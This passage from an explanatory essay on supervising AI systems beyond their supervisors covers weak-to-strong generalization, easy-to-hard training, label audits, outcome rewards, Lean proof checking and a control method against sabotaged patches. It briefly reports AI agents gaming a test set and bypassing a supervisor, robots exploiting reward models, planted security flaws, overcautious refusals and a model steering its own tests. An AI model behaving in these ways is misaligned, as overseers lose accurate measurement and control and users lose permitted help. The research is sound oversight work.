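In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a harder version of this bet, in which the supervisor labels everything and gets some of it wrong. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the AI system. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels.

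Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

In one experiment, an old image classifier labeled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on the old classifier's labels. In the second case it therefore beat the old classifier by 7.6 points, which is 42% of the 18.3-point lead it had when trained on correct labels.

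The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
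| Preferences between ChatGPT's replies | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on the conversations without the preference labels |

Students almost always beat their supervisors, even though they were trained to copy them. Results were worst on the preference data, where the task is closest to what a supervisor does in RLHF.

The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, and nobody selected them for difficulty. "Hard" means only that the small model often got them wrong. One of the 22 language datasets was a round of Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool a model. But Burns and colleagues disguise the datasets' names in their results, so readers can't tell how the students did on it.

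### Letting the student disagree

Much of the remaining gap came from the student copying the supervisor's mistakes. On the preference data, the student's accuracy often rose, then fell as it began to learn those mistakes, before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

The remedy that worked best on the language questions was a confidence loss, an extra term in the quantity that training minimizes. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture of that label and the student's prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives a patch a 20% chance of being correct, while the student's prediction favors "correct", which counts as 100%. If the student's prediction has a weight of 75%, the new target is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100%, or 80%, so training pushes the student toward its own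 answer.

With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly on questions the supervisor had gotten wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct labels, which it had never seen, better than the labels it had trained on. When the student was not much larger than the supervisor, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

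The method doesn't distinguish correct disagreements from mistaken ones. It strengthens the student's existing leanings, so it helps only where the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. It also relied on knowing that half of the answers in the data were correct, which developers may not know.

### Nine agents on the same problem

The best recent result came from AI agents. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported on a search for better ways to train a strong model, with 4 billion parameters, on labels from a weak one with 0.5 billion. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days looking for better methods and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

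*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes several of the methods. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the text, and recovered 75% of the gap. Another recovered 78% by estimating how often the supervisor was wrong on each kind of example, using clues such as its confidence and whether the strong model gave the same label, and then correcting the labels. Unlike ordinary noise correction, this method allows the error rate to vary from case to case.

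The 97% is probably inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so used the test set to guide their search. Some also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Their best method also worked on two new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the code results worse, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were poor on code.

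Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, by having the model choose A or B without any reasoning.

Some agents also bypassed the weak supervisor. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. On code, agents ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers disqualified these entries.

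The search also depended on correct labels, which would be missing in practice. The agents never saw the labels directly, but every score they received was based on them. With scenarios that nobody can label, developers would have to choose a method on some other task and hope that it transfers. The results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the method often won't transfer.

### Training on easy questions

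A supervisor who labels only easy cases should make few mistakes for the model to copy, but the rule the model learns may not carry over to hard cases. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In grade-school mathematics, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven. All the questions came from existing benchmarks, and no adversary chose them.

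"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" compared models' accuracy on hard questions after supervision on easy questions, on hard questions, and with no supervision. Easy supervision usually gave 70–100% of the benefit of hard supervision. When the test was college-level science, supervision on eighth-grade questions gave 74% of the benefit and supervision on third-grade questions gave 57%. These percentages are shares of the improvement from hard supervision, not accuracy. If a model scored 50% with no supervision, 54% with easy supervision and 55% with hard supervision, easy supervision would give 80% of the benefit, but the model would still miss nearly half the questions.

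Hase and colleagues also added errors to the labels, making them twice as common on hard questions as on easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on the hard test than training on hard ones. This gives developers a reason to leave out generated cases that the supervisor often mislabels.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed transferring the skill of judging solutions instead of producing them. They used competition mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty and treated levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained a reward model to check each step of solutions to the easier problems, then used it to score attempts at the hard ones.

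In the main result, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.0% of a mixed test, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model, which had used supervision at every difficulty level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. In the version with human labels for each step, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, or roughly seven more of the test's 260 or so hard problems. With another training algorithm and dataset, adding unlabeled hard problems lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

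The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished attempts. In a programming test, a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 attempts at each interview-level problem, which raised the share solved from 6.0% for a single attempt to 10.7%. Judging seems to transfer further than solving, as Sun and colleagues conclude, but the solve rate here was low to begin with.

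Other results are less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that people found easy and tested them on harder ones. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them. Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved performance across the whole range of difficulty. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems did not generalize to harder ones, while those trained on the hardest problems did best overall.

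These findings may conflict less than they appear to. Hase and colleagues often gave the model only ten examples in its prompt. Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college chemistry, but if it already knows some, they can show it what kind of answer to give. Easy chess puzzles don't teach the skill that hard ones require. On this reading, easy supervision can bring out what a model already knows but can't replace training on hard cases. It would help in scenarios where the model knows more than its supervisor, but do little where neither knows enough.

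### Labels that predict one another

A model that already has the right concept might not need outside labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have the model search for a set of labels that fit together. The search begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradiction, such as two different answers to one question both marked true. It keeps the change if the labels as a whole become easier to predict from one another, and occasionally keeps a change that makes them harder to predict, to avoid getting stuck. It can also revisit earlier labels, so it usually recovers from a bad start.

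The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels:

| Task | Accuracy after training on outside labels | Accuracy after training on its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 68.0% |
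| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

The last task is the only one where the researchers showed that people did badly. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on a sample of ordinary blog posts, which nobody had chosen to be misleading. The method was right nearly 80% of the time, so the model had a skill that human labels would not have brought out.

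Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure how closely the assistant met Anthropic's usual standard and can't reveal mistakes that this reward model shares.

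Labels can be consistent with each other and still not match what the supervisor wants. In one test, the researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that such methods work because they favor the answers that are most likely as a whole under the pretrained model, which is the best available guide to which answers are plausible. By the same logic, a misconception that runs through the model's training data would also produce coherent labels, much as a misconception can win a majority vote in self-play.

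*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this weakness in methods that use no labels and methods that learn from labeled easy examples. It used datasets in which some feature other than truth was prominent, and every method did worse on them. Many methods were also overconfident on questions of values, which the paper uses as examples of tasks where no method could find the answer. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but not all. According to the paper, such failures could go unnoticed when there are no correct labels to compare against.

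### Errors that are easy to copy

The main objection to these experiments, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a small model's mistakes may be unusually easy for a student model to avoid copying. Their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, perhaps because one model's errors are hard for another to predict. People's mistakes should be easier to predict, since language models learn from human writing and a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included.

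The researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. In another test, they compared two sets of labels with the same number of errors. The student improved substantially on its supervisor when the errors were random, but barely improved when it could reproduce them exactly.

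This was an extreme case, since real questions don't come with the supervisor's verdict written on them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theoretical reply, arguing that pretraining can start a strong model close enough to the right answer that what it learns outweighs the supervisor's systematic bias. Without pretraining, the strong model fails. This shows that a student can overcome a bias, but it doesn't show that the student will overcome one that pretraining has also taught it to predict. The blog posts are better evidence because those human errors were real, but there the method succeeded by ignoring people's labels. Prompting the model with those labels did not bring out its full ability.

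If the supervisor labels only easy cases, the student has few mistakes to copy, but it could still learn to predict the supervisor's judgments instead of learning the intended rule, as in the diamond vault example. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that models often apply the intended rule to harder cases anyway, at least across the gaps in difficulty tested.

Researchers had to be able to measure those distances. Every result here compares the model's answers with known ones, so somebody could label the hard cases. Hase and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for questions that no amount of human effort can answer reliably, such as open scientific problems. The models may also have read some of the test questions, or discussions of them, during pretraining. The experiment with pictures partly addresses this second concern, because the stronger vision model had never seen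 a classification label before and still recovered 42% of the gap, but people had labeled those pictures too, so the first concern remains.

An adversarial generator adds another difficulty because, if a model extends the intended rule to 95% of hard cases, the generator will search for the other 5%. Without correct labels, it would have to find them using another signal, such as disagreement between models, which doesn't show which answer is right.

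### Test cases that the supervisor can judge

The model could help determine what its supervisor wants by designing new cases. The generator would look for scenarios that are simple enough for the supervisor to judge and for which two explanations of the existing labels predict different labels, rather than scenarios on which the model fails.

Suppose the coding assistant considers two explanations equally likely: the reviewer approves patches that pass ordinary test runs, or the reviewer approves patches that remove the fault. Past cases rarely distinguish them. The assistant writes a ten-line program with a patch that passes 50 test runs, and adds a step-by-step trace of one rare sequence of events in which the patched program still swaps two payments. The reviewer should approve the patch under the first explanation and reject it under the second. If the reviewer's verdict on such a short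 program reflects their real standard 95% of the time, a rejection makes the second explanation 19 times as likely as the first. If it does so only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. One rejection in a clear case can therefore provide about as much evidence as seven independent rejections in confusing ones.

To find such cases, the assistant has to know where it is uncertain. Developers could train several copies on the same labels and look for simple programs they disagree on. The assistant could use similar tests to find the supervisor's mistakes. If it suspects that a reviewer preferred an answer because it was flattering, it can remove the flattery from both answers and ask again. If the verdict changes, the flattery probably decided the first one, and the reviewer can then say whether it should have.

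These tests can't rule out a third explanation, that the assistant should approve whatever the reviewer would approve, because it matches the intended rule on every case the reviewer judges correctly. The assistant could instead ask about the principle, such as whether to approve a patch that passes every check the reviewer knows how to make but will still swap two payments once a month. The reviewer can say no without understanding the payment software. But an assistant that had learned to predict the reviewer would also predict that answer, and could still approve such patches. The answer helps only if training leads the assistant to apply it to patches the reviewer can't judge, which is the same kind of generalization the test cases were meant to ensure.

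The method also depends on the assistant to choose revealing cases. A model that benefited from a lax standard could propose tests on which the lax and strict standards agree. In their plan for using weak supervision, Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models won't have long-term goals of their own and so won't deceive anyone in this way, but they note that this assumption still needs checking.

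## What should be done with a scenario nobody can label?

A supervisor can't judge some scenarios even with help, and nobody can check whether the model has applied the right rule from easier ones. The team first has to notice that a scenario is beyond its supervisor. It can then discard the scenario, score the outcome instead of asking for a verdict, have the model hold back, or fix the standard that failed to give an answer.

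### Noticing the problem

The obvious check is to have several people label the same scenario and look for disagreement, but *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) shows how much this can miss. Medical professionals, trainees and AI researchers checked chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors, one section at a time. They disagreed about 402 of the 1,741 sections that contained a claim. They were unanimous on the other 1,339, and saw an error in only six of those.

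GPT-5 then flagged another 389 sections, on which the annotators had not disagreed. Medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed these and the disputed ones, and found errors in most of the combined set. By the medical experts' verdicts, a single annotator had caught only 21% of the errors. The annotators were probably somewhat better than that suggests, because the reviewers read GPT-5's comments and counted some faults, such as missing information, that the annotators' instructions did not cover. Still, a developer who treated the annotators' unanimous verdicts as the truth would have counted 98% of GPT-5's flags on those sections as false alarms, while the experts confirmed 90% of its flags.

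The reviewers also left some questions unsettled. When two fact-checkers saw the same section, they agreed 67% of the time. The medical experts reported needing to do more research for 12% of their judgments, and a labeling form should make that easy to report.

Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

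*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Three leading models from different companies each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 3/2.12, or 1.4 judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, were worth 3.5. A panel that mixed strong and weak models was worth more by this measure, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

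In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences and all gave the same verdict on 319. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about nearly all of these, but the models were wrong about 29. Some of those 29 verdicts may be defensible, because the standard was the majority view of 100 people and many of the pairs were ones that people dispute. Unanimity works better as a reason to recheck a label than as proof that the label is right. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) lists 134 of 1,500 image questions for which all usable model answers agreed with each other but contradicted the answer key, and leaves the verdict to a later check.

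A small set of scenarios with known answers is more informative, because it shows how often the supervisor is wrong and in which direction. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used this kind of measurement to check ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that earlier classifiers had failed on. About 36% of the labels were wrong by direct count. But the annotator who checked part of the collection was known to accept 29% of wrong labels as correct, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 44%.

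Known answers are also the only way to tell whether a supervisor's confidence is calibrated, meaning that the supervisor is right about 80% of the time when 80% sure. Bowman and colleagues' participants were sometimes wrong even when their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, and only the answer key showed these errors.

Any audit should include scenarios on which the supervisors agreed and sample the generator's latest output. It also has to be fairly large, because if experts check 60 labels and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%.

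### Measuring the outcome

When an attempt has a visible result, the team can reward the result instead of asking how a person would have done the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, did this with robot arms that assembled computer parts, furniture and a car dashboard. For each task, a person typically spent about five minutes driving the arm to collect examples of success and failure. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its output as the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robot started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and on most tasks a person took over when it got into trouble, as in HG-DAgger.

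HG-DAgger trains a robot to copy human corrections. Luo and colleagues' robot could use or abandon the corrections, depending on which actions led to success. It succeeded 100% of the time on every task and worked 1.8 times as fast as robots trained by imitation, which succeeded 49.7% of the time on average with at least a comparable amount of human data. Imitation succeeded 2% of the time at fitting a timing belt over two pulleys.

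The robot still needed live human corrections, and without them it never assembled the dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations. But a correction only had to get the robot to a point from which it could succeed, which is easier than showing it the best move.

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a robot trained on outcomes with the expert who had given the demonstrations. In the time the robot took to push a T-shaped block into position 20 times, the expert managed 17 and beginners 13. This comparison covered only one task, in which a formula scored the block's position. On the other tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded. For towel folding, that person had to recognize a folded towel but didn't have to be good at folding one by remote control.

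People still have to recognize success correctly, and handing that job to a general-purpose AI model is risky. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best model was right 77% of the time, with successes and failures weighted equally. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks where success depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was unclear, models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. The test left out the strongest models of the time, so these figures may be low, but cropping the picture to the relevant area improved the best model's score by only about two points.

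Mistakes in that direction are the dangerous ones, because a robot can learn to cause them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot was trained to assemble a nut using rewards predicted by an AI model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports the same pattern with GPT-5 and Gemini as judges. The errors can be simple. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a model built for robotics gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel.

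Classification was easier for Luo and colleagues. Each of their classifiers judged a single task from cameras chosen for it, usually with over 95% accuracy, and the researchers could collect more examples when they noticed mistakes. A generator that keeps changing the task would remove much of this advantage.

Outcomes also don't show whether the model reached the answer through sound reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 pieces of written reasoning by AI models. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained an error, and a reward based on the answer would have reinforced all 154.

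### Checking proofs by machine

A proof checker grades the reasoning itself, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. In the programming language Lean, for example, mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularized, all unresolved in August 2026. AI systems had to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, and four other models settled none. GPT-6 Astra settled three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets.

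In one of these results, GPT-6 Astra proved that a certain kind of infinite network can't always be built, although Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that it could. Such a check is valuable because a supervisor who used the experts' best guess as an answer key would have marked this correct answer wrong. These runs were tests, not training, but the same check could supply a reward.

The software still has to resist cheating. A model might prove a slightly different statement, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a tool that compares each submission with the original statement and rechecks the whole proof in isolation. They still have to trust Lean's core program, Comparator and the environment it runs in.

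People also have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. One conjecture in the set is that for every whole number *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/*x*. Suppose somebody wrote this in Lean using whole-number division, which rounds down. For every *n* above 4, 4/*n* would become 0, and so would 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A model could then prove the statement in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though it wouldn't prove the real conjecture.

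AI wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements. Bloom reviewed them, but *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain and that Epoch AI is seeking further expert review. Some of the informal problem statements are also ambiguous. In an earlier project, an AI system disproved one reading of an Erdős problem about density and proved another, while a third remains open. For several problems in the set, Bloom had to choose the version that best captured the spirit of the question.

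Formal proofs can take a great deal of work to write. An OpenAI model's proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written version could cite. A model that finds a correct argument but can't formalize it gets no reward. A verified proof also doesn't give people an understanding of why the result is true. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" the new proofs. Most of what language models do, such as giving advice, has no formal statement to check.

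### Holding back

If nobody can measure the outcome in time, the model can decline to answer, ask for a review or take a cautious default. Developers could train this by awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), so with a *c* of 4 the model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. Scoring the answers requires labels, however, so developers would have to train on scenarios that somebody can judge and hope that the model is also cautious on those nobody can. The model can also become too cautious, as apparently happened with the R-Quest solver, which rejected many valid questions along with the invalid ones.

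Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, leave the model unchanged and control which of its actions go ahead. The model proposes several actions and rates each one. The list always includes a default that the method assumes is harmless, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers then score every action, and the penalty for action *a* is the total difference between its scores and the default's:

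Δ(*a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(default)|,

where *qᵢ* is the score from overseer *i*. The system carries out the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*), where *U* is the model's own rating and *λ* is the level of caution. Afterward it learns the loss *ℓ*, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and changes *λ* to *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*). The developer chooses *α*, the tolerated rate of harm, and *η*, the size of each adjustment.

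With *α* at 5% and *η* at 0.3, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm to about one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that after *N* decisions the rate is at most

*α* + [(*λ*ₘ − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1] / *N*.

Here *λ*₀ is the starting level of caution and *λ*ₘ is a level at which the system always chooses the default. If *λ*₀ is 0 and *λ*ₘ is 3, the bound after 300 decisions is 5% + 11/300, or 8.7%. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

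In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, each with a different amount of effort, for each of 300 software issues. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch was the default. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, and each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

| Tolerated rate of harm | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
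|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% setting it solved only half as many issues as the unrestricted model. The overseers' scores also added little. Picking the thorough patch on a random one in eleven issues, and the default on the rest, would have let through the same 5% of flawed patches and solved about 13.5% of issues. But a developer would have to know the 55% figure in advance to do that. Overman and Bayati's method finds the right level of caution by itself, and it stayed within about two points of its target when the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. In a text-based game, by contrast, the method with a 15% target cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations from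 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the score.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that a hard scenario can break. The default has to be harmless, which it isn't if leaving a payment fault unrepaired also costs customers money. At least one overseer must score each risky action differently from the default, because an action with no penalty can go ahead at any level of caution. Somebody must also find out afterward whether the action did harm. Late reports only delay the adjustment, but harm that nobody recognizes never raises *λ*, so the method suits only scenarios that are eventually labeled. Overman and Bayati also warn that a limit on the average rate of harm is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

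### Repairing the standard

Sometimes reviewers understand a scenario but still can't label it, because the written rules support two answers or none. AI companies set out how their models should behave in documents called constitutions or model specifications, and training labels often depend on these documents. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for gaps in them much as a generator searches for failures in a model.

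The researchers, from Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere, started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They sampled 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve its computing costs, which forces a choice between following instructions and giving good business advice. They also wrote variants in which the user clearly favored one value. From more than 410,000 requests, they selected about 300,000 that differed enough to draw out different behavior.

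Twelve models from four companies answered. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value, and the spread of these scores measured disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things, so a more informative test used five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same published Model Spec. Three AI judges read the 2025 version and decided whether each answer complied. The majority of judges faulted all five models on 1.1% of random requests and on 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, one principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information,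 so any answer to a request with a plausible research purpose can violate at least one of them.

The judges often disagreed about compliance. Any two gave the same verdict 68–77% of the time, and overall agreement was moderate (Fleiss's kappa of 0.42). In one case, a parent asked a model for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. OpenAI's o3 judged that this complied because nothing in the course was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. The researchers checked such cases and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the text rather than carelessness. Training on either judge's verdict would settle a question that the document's writers had left open.

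Searching for scenarios where models disagree doesn't uncover every fault. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although their instructions in the Model Spec were to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement alone would have missed this fault, which could lie in the models, the Model Spec or both.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did not rewrite the document and train a model on the new version, so it is not known how much a rewrite would help. Better instructions help people, as they did when the experts in *Multimodal RewardBench* had to agree. But each new rule can conflict with an old one, and if the document leaves more to the model's judgment, the supervisor has the harder job of deciding whether the model judged well.

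### A decision procedure

A team whose generator keeps finding harder scenarios could work through these steps:

1. **Audit the labels.** Have better-informed reviewers check a random sample of the latest scenarios, including ones on which the supervisors agreed. Keep training on the labels while the supervisor's error rate there is well below the model's.
2. **If the supervisor is confidently wrong, look for an outcome to measure.** For the payment patch, a simulator could run millions of overlapping payments and count the swaps. Then audit the simulator, especially if the reward rises faster than expected.
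3. **If the supervisor knows the case is too hard but a slower review could settle it, defer.** Keep the old payment software running if that is safe, and add the scenario to training when the verdict arrives.
4. **If informed reviewers disagree about what the rules require, amend the rules.** Then label the affected scenarios again.
5. **If no answer could be right, repair or remove the scenario.** A few such cases are worth keeping to teach the model to point out the contradiction, as long as valid but difficult ones are mixed in.
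6. **If none of this works, leave the scenario out of training and keep a record of it.** The model may still meet similar cases after release, so don't let it act on them without approval. If no reviewer can assess a change to the payment system and no test can exercise it, the change should not go live.
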